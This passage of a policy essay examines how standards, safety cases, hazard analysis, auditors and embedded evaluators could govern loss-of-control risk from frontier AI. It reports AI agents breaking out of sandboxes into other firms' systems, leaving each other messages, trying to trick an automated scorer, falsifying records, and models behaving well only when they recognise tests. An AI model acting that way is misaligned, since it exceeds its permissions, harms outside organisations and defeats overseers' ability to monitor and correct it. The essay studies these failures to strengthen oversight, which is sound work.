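Independence is harder to achieve. A tester could reach 30,000 trials by writing 300 scenarios and running each one 100 times. But if the model nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, the repetitions add little, and the evidence is closer to that from 300 trials. The upper bound is then about 1%, a hundred times higher than 30,000 independent trials would give. A standard would have to count distinct scenarios as well as runs, and somebody would have to judge whether those scenarios resemble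 the situations in which the model will be used.

### Models that recognise tests

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes signs that the model can tell when it is being evaluated. Such a model might behave well because it has recognised the test.

If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them, only one trial in ten provides information about its behaviour outside recognised tests. 30,000 clean trials then count as only 3,000, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises 99% of tests, the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognises them all, no number of clean trials provides evidence of how it would behave when it thought nobody was testing it.

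A tester could correct for this if they knew what proportion of tests the model recognises, but they don't. Counting the times a model mentions a test in its chain of thought gives only a minimum, because the model may recognise other tests without mentioning them. This is another way behaviour tests depend on monitorability.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an attempt to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Tests like this should be harder for a model to tell apart from real work. Developers can also monitor the model after deployment, but that evidence arrives only after they have decided to go further.

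Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The July agents knew that an automated scorer would grade them, and they broke into another company partly to learn how to trick the scorer. Test failures are therefore still informative, and a standard could reasonably stop a developer after a serious failure without treating a clean record as enough to let it continue.

### Security, internal use and shutdown

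Four other requirements concern the company more than the model, and most of them are easier to check.

| Requirement | What could count as a pass | Usable measure in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | A skilled outside team, with agreed time and resources, fails to copy the weights even when it starts with an employee's access | Partly. Companies already commission break-in tests, but a better attacker might succeed |
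| Limits on internal use | Each agent has only the permissions on a written list, and the model passes behaviour tests before more staff can use it | Partly. Logs can confirm the permissions, but the tests have no agreed pass mark |
| Shutdown | In an unannounced drill, staff stop every copy and cancel its passwords within a fixed time | Yes for a model that doesn't resist; no for one that does |
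| Response plan | Staff handle a simulated escape, with a named person and a deputy for each decision | Yes |

Weight security matters to loss of control because a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) cites an October incident in which researchers from the startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached its model weights. The incident still shows why a standard should rely more on attempted break-ins than on a company's description of its defences.

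OpenAI tightened its limits on internal use after July. It restricted network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more of its staff could use the model, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU and Californian laws, applies to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. A shared standard could cover all internal use, since internal models caused most of the trouble in July.

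Somebody also has to be able to withdraw permissions. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks and found a named authority that could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but none that could reduce it. They also found that the frameworks did not identify who writes the rules that sandboxes and access controls enforce. Reviewers might approve each change to those rules on its merits without noticing that, together, the changes had given agents much more freedom. A standard could address both problems with little effort by requiring companies to name the people responsible.

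Shutdown time is better measured from the agent's first unauthorised action, so that it includes the time people take to notice the action and decide what to do. If timing started when a manager gave the order, a company could pass by stopping its agents within five minutes of it, but in July the order would have come about a week too late. A shutdown drill should also cover machines outside the company, because the July agents had taken over an application on another firm's cloud service. Even then, a drill with a compliant model can't show that people could stop one that had hidden copies of itself.

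Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes an existing response plan at OpenAI that standardises how staff sort incidents by urgency, investigate them and report them externally. Testing the plan in an exercise would show whether it works, and an outsider could observe the test.

### What counts as an incident

Lehane proposed requiring companies to notify victims promptly in writing. The duty would apply if, during development or testing, a company's model bypassed another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed that organisation's protected systems or confidential information. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

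It would not have covered the warnings before the attack. In May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but no one has reported that the agents had broken into anyone else's systems by then. The research cluster they later took over belonged to OpenAI. Lehane separately supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but in September OpenAI was still deciding which ones to include.

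A definition for loss of control could instead list events that an engineer could recognise in the logs:

- A model used a network, account or machine outside its permissions.
- A model copied its own weights without authorisation.
- A model disabled, evaded or misled a monitor.
- Staff tried to stop a model and could not do so within the time limit.

None of these depends on whether anyone suffered harm or what the model intended. Harm could still determine how quickly a company must report and to whom, as it does under existing law. A company might record minor events in a log that inspectors can read and report the worst ones directly to a regulator.

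The list would produce a lot of reports, so a developer could group cases with the same cause and report how many there were, instead of filing a separate form for each small falsification in the July transcripts.

Raw incident totals would also make careful companies look worse. If one developer monitors all its runs and finds 40 incidents, while another monitors a tenth of its runs and finds 10, the second looks safer but probably had about 100. Each company should report how many runs it did and what share it monitored. With these figures and common definitions, researchers could begin to build a record for estimating the risk.

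### Safety cases

A developer could meet every requirement above without showing that its safeguards are enough together. A safety case addresses this with a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptably low for a particular use in a particular environment. Other safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, use safety cases.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the usual method for making a safety case. The designer first decides which parts of the world count as the system, then specifies the conditions in which it will operate. The designer assesses how likely and how severe the possible harms are, reduces them, and collects evidence for each step of the argument. This work continues from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

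A checklist records whether a developer has done certain things, whereas a safety case has to explain why those things make the system safe. A checklist for OpenAI's cybersecurity tests might have asked whether the agents ran in a sandbox and whether someone was monitoring them. OpenAI could have ticked both boxes. A safety case would have claimed that the tests posed little risk to outsiders, and it might have rested on three supporting claims:

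- The agents can't reach the internet, as attempts to get out of the sandbox have shown.
- If an agent does get out, an alarm reaches someone within a stated time, as drills have shown.
- That person can stop all the agents before they do serious damage.

Staff saw agents reaching the internet in May, which would have disproved the first claim. OpenAI would then have had to repair the safety case or stop the tests. This works only if the people who see such an event know that it contradicts the safety case.

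The argument needs a definition of acceptable risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish a capability threshold, which marks what a model can do, from a risk threshold, which states how much risk is too much. One of their examples of a risk threshold limits how much an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but companies have mostly preferred capability thresholds, which featured in every policy METR examined for the original 2024 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To turn that definition into a risk threshold, OpenAI would also have to state what probability of such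 harm it accepts.

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can make them look stronger together than they are. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes "defense in depth", in which layers of protection back each other up. Suppose there are three layers, and a model could get past each one 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, it gets past all three once in 8,000 attempts. But a model capable of defeating one layer may well defeat the next. If a model that gets past the first layer has a 50% chance of getting past the second, and then a 50% chance of getting past the third, it escapes once in 80 attempts. A safety case would have to justify assuming independence, and reviewers should check that justification early.

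In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that engineers can't fully predict. Some companies already had a version of the idea. One plan in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on LessWrong, permits general release only after a governance body approves a safety case.

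Long doubts that the method will transfer to highly capable AI, because applying it soon raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work. The system's boundary is hard to define because an agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can gain access to new tools, accounts and machines while it works. A general-purpose model also has no short list of operating conditions. Safety engineers usually concentrate on intended use rather than deliberate attacks, but a misaligned model could act like an attacker inside the system.

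### Hazard analysis

Before arguing that a system is safe, a developer needs to know what could go wrong. Traditional methods such as fault trees start with an accident and trace it back to parts that failed. Carlucci and colleagues rejected these methods for analyzing loss of control because it could develop gradually without anything breaking. For example, a monitor might work as designed and send its alerts after 30 minutes to a reviewer who responds promptly. That would still be too late if the agent needed only ten minutes to cause harm.

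They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst works through it in stages:

1. List the losses that nobody would accept, such as losing control of the company's own code and computers.
2. Identify hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses.
3. Draw the control structure: who or what gives instructions to each part of the system, and what information comes back.
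4. For each instruction, ask how it could be unsafe. It may be missing, wrong, too early or too late, or it may stop too soon or go on too long.
5. Work out how each unsafe instruction could come about, and write a requirement that prevents it.

One of the eight hazards in their analysis is that safeguards don't match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. An analyst turns this hazard into a requirement that safeguards match or exceed the model's capabilities at all times, then adds what must happen if the safeguards fall behind.

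Applied to July, the method would have directed attention to the instruction to stop the tests. The instruction came too late because OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the warning in May and the alarm was slow. An analyst could have raised both possibilities in advance without estimating how likely they were.

STPA doesn't require probabilities, which is its main advantage while nobody has good ones for loss of control. But this also means it can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is better at finding the claims that a safety case needs to support. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards, so requiring "an STPA" would not be enough to produce comparable results. A standard could require a developer to publish the list of hazards, the requirement that addresses each one, the person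 responsible and the evidence that the requirement holds. A rival or a regulator could then look for omissions.

### Is the science ready?

The first reason to wait is that experts do not agree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and finds no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI. Most existing AI standards predate these models and address narrower systems. The paper's example is ISO/IEC 42001, which OpenAI lists among the influences on its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Some new safety practices may even undermine established ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on evaluations also calls the science of measuring AI safety "relatively immature".

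A standard that locked in the wrong measure could do harm, because companies would spend money on it and might stop looking for a better one once they were certified. Developers' own rules have already become outdated quickly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was replacing its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, 16 months after the previous revision.

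But Ziosi and colleagues do not treat every open problem as a reason to wait. They sort the problems into three groups: those on which scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. A standard could help most with the last group. For example, a developer can name the person who can stop a training run, and measure how long stopping it takes, without first resolving the scientific disagreements.

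In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI wants to work out good practice with developers first, which could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to impose requirements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to move sooner, by establishing the safeguards people already agree on and strengthening them as they learn. Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an even more ambitious American proposal, government agencies would publish a common scale of hazard levels within six months, with safeguards for each level, and test it against real incidents. The scale would cover loss of control and be modelled on biosafety levels, which set the protection a laboratory needs for a given germ.

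The comparison with biosafety is only partly helpful. Scientists can usually establish how a known germ spreads and what kills it before they decide how to contain it, but they can't yet do the equivalent for a new AI model, especially one that can tell when it is being tested. A hazard scale for AI would therefore have to assign models to levels mainly by what they can do, and assume the worst about what they are inclined to do.

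Westover accepts that the science is immature but draws a different conclusion. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety cases would therefore be complicated, rest on unprincipled judgements and come under heavy commercial pressure. He expects dangerous models to pass, and thinks that approving them would make matters worse. Auditors could also favour some companies without being detected, because there would be no clear rule to check their decisions against.

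He would use simpler limits while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or limit their spending on computing for such research to 10% of its end-of-2026 level. These rules are crude and would sometimes delay harmless work, but an inspector could check compliance without knowing whether a model is safe.

He objects that safety cases would act too late because they would block only the release of dangerous models. This applies less to OpenAI's version, because OpenAI wants the documentation before training continues. His point about evidence is harder to answer. Process requirements such as drills, named decision-makers and common incident definitions could go into a standard now and would have improved the response in July, but they would not show that a much more capable model was safe.

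A standard therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which may be the usual result for the most capable models. The requirement to demonstrate safety has little force if a developer may continue unless reviewers can prove danger, but it could amount to an indefinite ban if the developer must stop until it can prove safety. One of Westover's own objections to safety cases is that an adversary might build powerful AI first if a pause lasts too long. A workable compromise would let a developer continue with a smaller training run, fewer permissions or a shorter period before the next review until it has better evidence. OpenAI did something like this during its August pause.

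## Who could check a developer from the inside?

Outsiders can't tell from a company's published reports whether it has enough evidence to continue. The training logs, transcripts and approval records stay inside the company, so someone has to go in and read them. A hired auditor could do this under contract for a limited period, much as an accounting firm examines a company's accounts. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's. A government inspector works for a public authority and relies on legal powers.

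| | Hired auditor | Embedded evaluator | Government inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | What the contract lists, often a few models and selected documents | In principle, what a member of staff sees, including models still in training | What the law lets them demand, or what the company agrees to show |
| Who pays them | Usually the company | The company or charitable donors | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry |
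| Whom they report to | The company, and the public if the contract allows | The company and, after redactions, the public | The authority, which may keep the findings secret |
| Whether they can stop anything | No, but they can refuse to endorse a claim | No, but they can publish a warning | Yes, if the law gives the authority that power |

The inspector's powers vary by country. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The American and British government institutes, which Anthropic lists among its outside evaluators, test models by agreement and can't order the company to delay a release.

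### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has spent three weeks testing one model can vouch for much less than one who has spent years inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels so that people relying on an audit know how much confidence it justifies. The cost figures are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

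| Level | Access | Example of a claim it could support | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
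| 2: moderate | Samples of training logs, computing records, safety cases and staff interviews, over months | The company's capability tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Every model's inner workings, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything, over several years | The company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
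| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company is obeying an agreed restriction, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

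The gap between levels 2 and 3 is especially important for loss of control. At level 2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the sampled material is representative. If a company has 50 internal models and one is dangerous, an auditor who examines five at random has a 10% chance of including it, but the chance could be zero if the company picks the five.

Brundage and colleagues call one version of this error "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor approves the most visible system while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computers and who makes its safety decisions. For example, an audit of GPT-5.6 Sol before July could have been accurate about that model and still missed the research model behind most of the attack.

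An accurate audit can also go out of date within days, for example when an engineer gives a model a new tool or relaxes a filter. The paper recommends that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. If a standard accepted annual certificates without this condition, regulators would learn little from them about a company that changes its systems every week.

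### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. He made the commitment without waiting for rivals and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

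On September 18, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

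On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. The METR team has six members, who have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

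METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, as Boero (2026) also emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

This improves on the previous terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under an agreement that predated the change. The review was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company holds a veto, readers of published reviews can't know whether it blocked others.

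Amodei's list of duties for embedded evaluators doesn't include the power to stop a training run or a release. An evaluator who found something alarming could tell Anthropic's staff and then the public, but any further action would depend on how they reacted. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

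### OpenAI's narrower pilot

On September 12, Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme that OpenAI announced on November 16 but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies their internal workings).

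METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff do not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. For six weeks from early December, they can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also review selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish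 what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of such a model, so under these terms an assessor who had discovered their behaviour beforehand could not have warned the public. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than sending them only to managers, but the committee is still part of the organisation being assessed.

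Critics also object to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired in the autumn, had been its technical contact for the outside investigation of the July attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

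OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

The critics are right that conversations matter. Before the July attack, OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of what one team had seen, and an evaluator who could read both groups' messages might have made the connection. In the current pilot, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Mowshowitz quotes its assurance that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

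Short, narrow projects can still find faults. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, also found vulnerabilities. But three weeks isn't enough to show that a monitor has no holes, which is closer to what a developer needs to show if it wants permission to continue.

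### What bank supervisors missed

Both Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. In the largest American banks, government examiners work on site for long periods, read internal records and question staff. These examiners have more power than embedded AI evaluators, because a bank can't send them away and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. But METR has more freedom to disclose what it finds, since bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

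Supervisors can fail even when they have legal powers. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and were set to withdraw about $100 billion more the next, and regulators closed the bank.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision the following month. Its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. In three successive annual examinations, they had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank collapsed before they finished. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings at the time, about three times the average for similar banks.

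The supervisors had access and authority and knew about much of the problem, but they lacked urgency. An AI standard that put evaluators inside companies could repeat this failure if it let findings accumulate without consequences. To prevent this, the standard could set a deadline for fixing each serious finding. A developer that missed the deadline would automatically lose something, such as permission to run the affected agents, until it fixed the problem. A bank run takes a day or two, and the agents in July moved about as fast, so a process that takes months to turn a warning into an order would be too slow for either.

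### Money and access

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that causes trouble. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion, that would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Losing such a client would hurt Faculty far more, because it is much smaller. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses use AI, which gives it a reason to want the technology to look safe.

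METR and Transluce avoid part of this problem. Anthropic did not pay METR for its assessment of research speed, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But an evaluator that doesn't need a company's money still needs the company to grant it access. METR acknowledges that several companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. Its staff therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

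Goodfire's independence looks weakest. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### Redactions

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as unfixed weaknesses that attackers could exploit or training methods that competitors could copy. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is common practice in computer security and works well if it has a fixed end. Otherwise, a company could postpone publication until interest in the model had faded.

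Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment, which shows how much readers may have to rely on the evaluator's word. An evaluator who has seen the full text can at least judge whether the redactions were fair. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, examining the scope of the redactions and the company's stated reasons for them.

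Brundage and colleagues propose a harsher rule for missing evidence. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should infer that the missing evidence is unfavorable, as financial auditors do when a client withholds documents they need. This would remove the advantage of hiding bad news, though somebody neutral would have to settle disputes over what counts as a good reason.

### Too few people, and too many secrets

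The same few organisations keep appearing in these arrangements. METR has a team at Anthropic, two planned assessments at OpenAI, and a completed pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Placing six people at each of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index would take only 54 evaluators, but frontier companies want to hire the same specialists and can pay them more. Evaluators who hope to work for a company later may also be lenient with it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a cooling-off period before people move between companies and auditors in either direction.

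Reviewers need expertise as well as access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, argues that their skills must suit the particular system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. EconoTimes reports her example of a weaker model that outperforms a stronger one because the software around it is better. An evaluator who tested only the models would rank the two systems in the wrong order.

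An organisation that works for several rivals also accumulates secrets from each of them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near misses.

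Companies considering a merger face a similar problem and often use "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would be an advantage. An AI auditor could assign different staff to each developer and have them work on that developer's premises and machines. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which an evaluator can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

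### Remedies that other industries have tried

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did.

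For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, but together the changes worked with auditors from the same profession that had been misreporting before.

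Pooled funding and random assignment could work for AI too. Developers might pay a levy into a common fund, which would choose each developer's auditor. Brundage and colleagues already require someone other than the company to pay the auditor at their third level of assurance. Random assignment is harder while only a handful of organisations can do the work, because a biosecurity specialist might be assigned to examine an agent-monitoring system. It would become more useful as the number of qualified auditors grew.

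A levy doesn't guarantee independence if one company contributes too much of it. Washington Mutual, an American bank, provided 12% to 15% of its regulator's income in the years before it failed in 2008. A Senate investigation found that the regulator had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there over five years without forcing the bank to correct its lending. An AI fund would carry the same risk unless taxpayers covered part of the cost, because there are so few frontier developers.

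Accreditation means licensing auditors and withdrawing the licence from those who do poor work. Brundage and colleagues would create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress established in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The board inspects accounting firms' work, and in 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the general failure rate. Still, it suggests that licensing alone doesn't keep standards high and that auditors' work needs continued checking.

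Auditors could also send their complete reports to a public authority. At level 3, an oversight body would receive them and could inspect the audit itself. The authority could then act on evidence redacted from the public version. But an authority without its own experts might not understand the reports, and one that couldn't impose deadlines might know about problems without getting them fixed in time, as happened with the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank.

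None of these remedies removes one limit of the comparison with Gujarat, where engineers could repeat a smoke reading to find out who was right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standard claims about this risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra still values outside scrutiny. She took part in the investigation of the July attack, and she wants the evidence to be open enough for many researchers to argue over it.

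Her objection applies much more to a verdict that a model is safe than to a factual check, such as whether a training run matches the company's records. What a model is inclined to do is harder to judge, and even an accredited and properly funded auditor would still be giving an opinion. The evidence behind that opinion should therefore be shared with as many qualified people as security permits.

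## Could the companies enforce a standard among themselves?

An auditor's opinion makes little difference unless somebody acts on it. In the United States, several leading companies have promised to act on such opinions themselves. On September 29, 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six who signed as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

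### What the accord requires

The accord is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures. It promises "four layers of controls and audits" (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026) but contains no dates. On December 3, the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

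| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models don't hack into other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | December 31, 2026 |
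| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The promise about hacking followed incidents at three of the six companies. Besides the July attack, Mascellino mentions a testing incident at Meta and four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments.

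The accord covers models in training, so it would apply to an internal research model like the one behind most of the July attack. But each company writes its own minimum standards, so one could comply by requiring staff to read an alarm within ten minutes and another by allowing them a day.

A company that breaks its promises under the accord faces no penalty. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no penalty for missing the new deadlines either. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

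Other laws might still apply to a broken promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sued companies for breaking their published privacy promises. Its chairman also helps lead the task force, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. But the FTC would have to show that a company had misled consumers about something that mattered to them. That would be difficult if the company had promised only "robust" controls.

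### A fast common floor

The best argument for the accord is speed. The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, about a third of the time the EU took to write its Code of Practice. Five of the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* signed, including xAI, which had failed overall. A modest requirement could improve practice more at a company like xAI than at Anthropic, which already had outside evaluators in its offices.

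Supporters also see value in avoiding legislation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg argued that several layers of auditing would help convince the public that the technology works as intended. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

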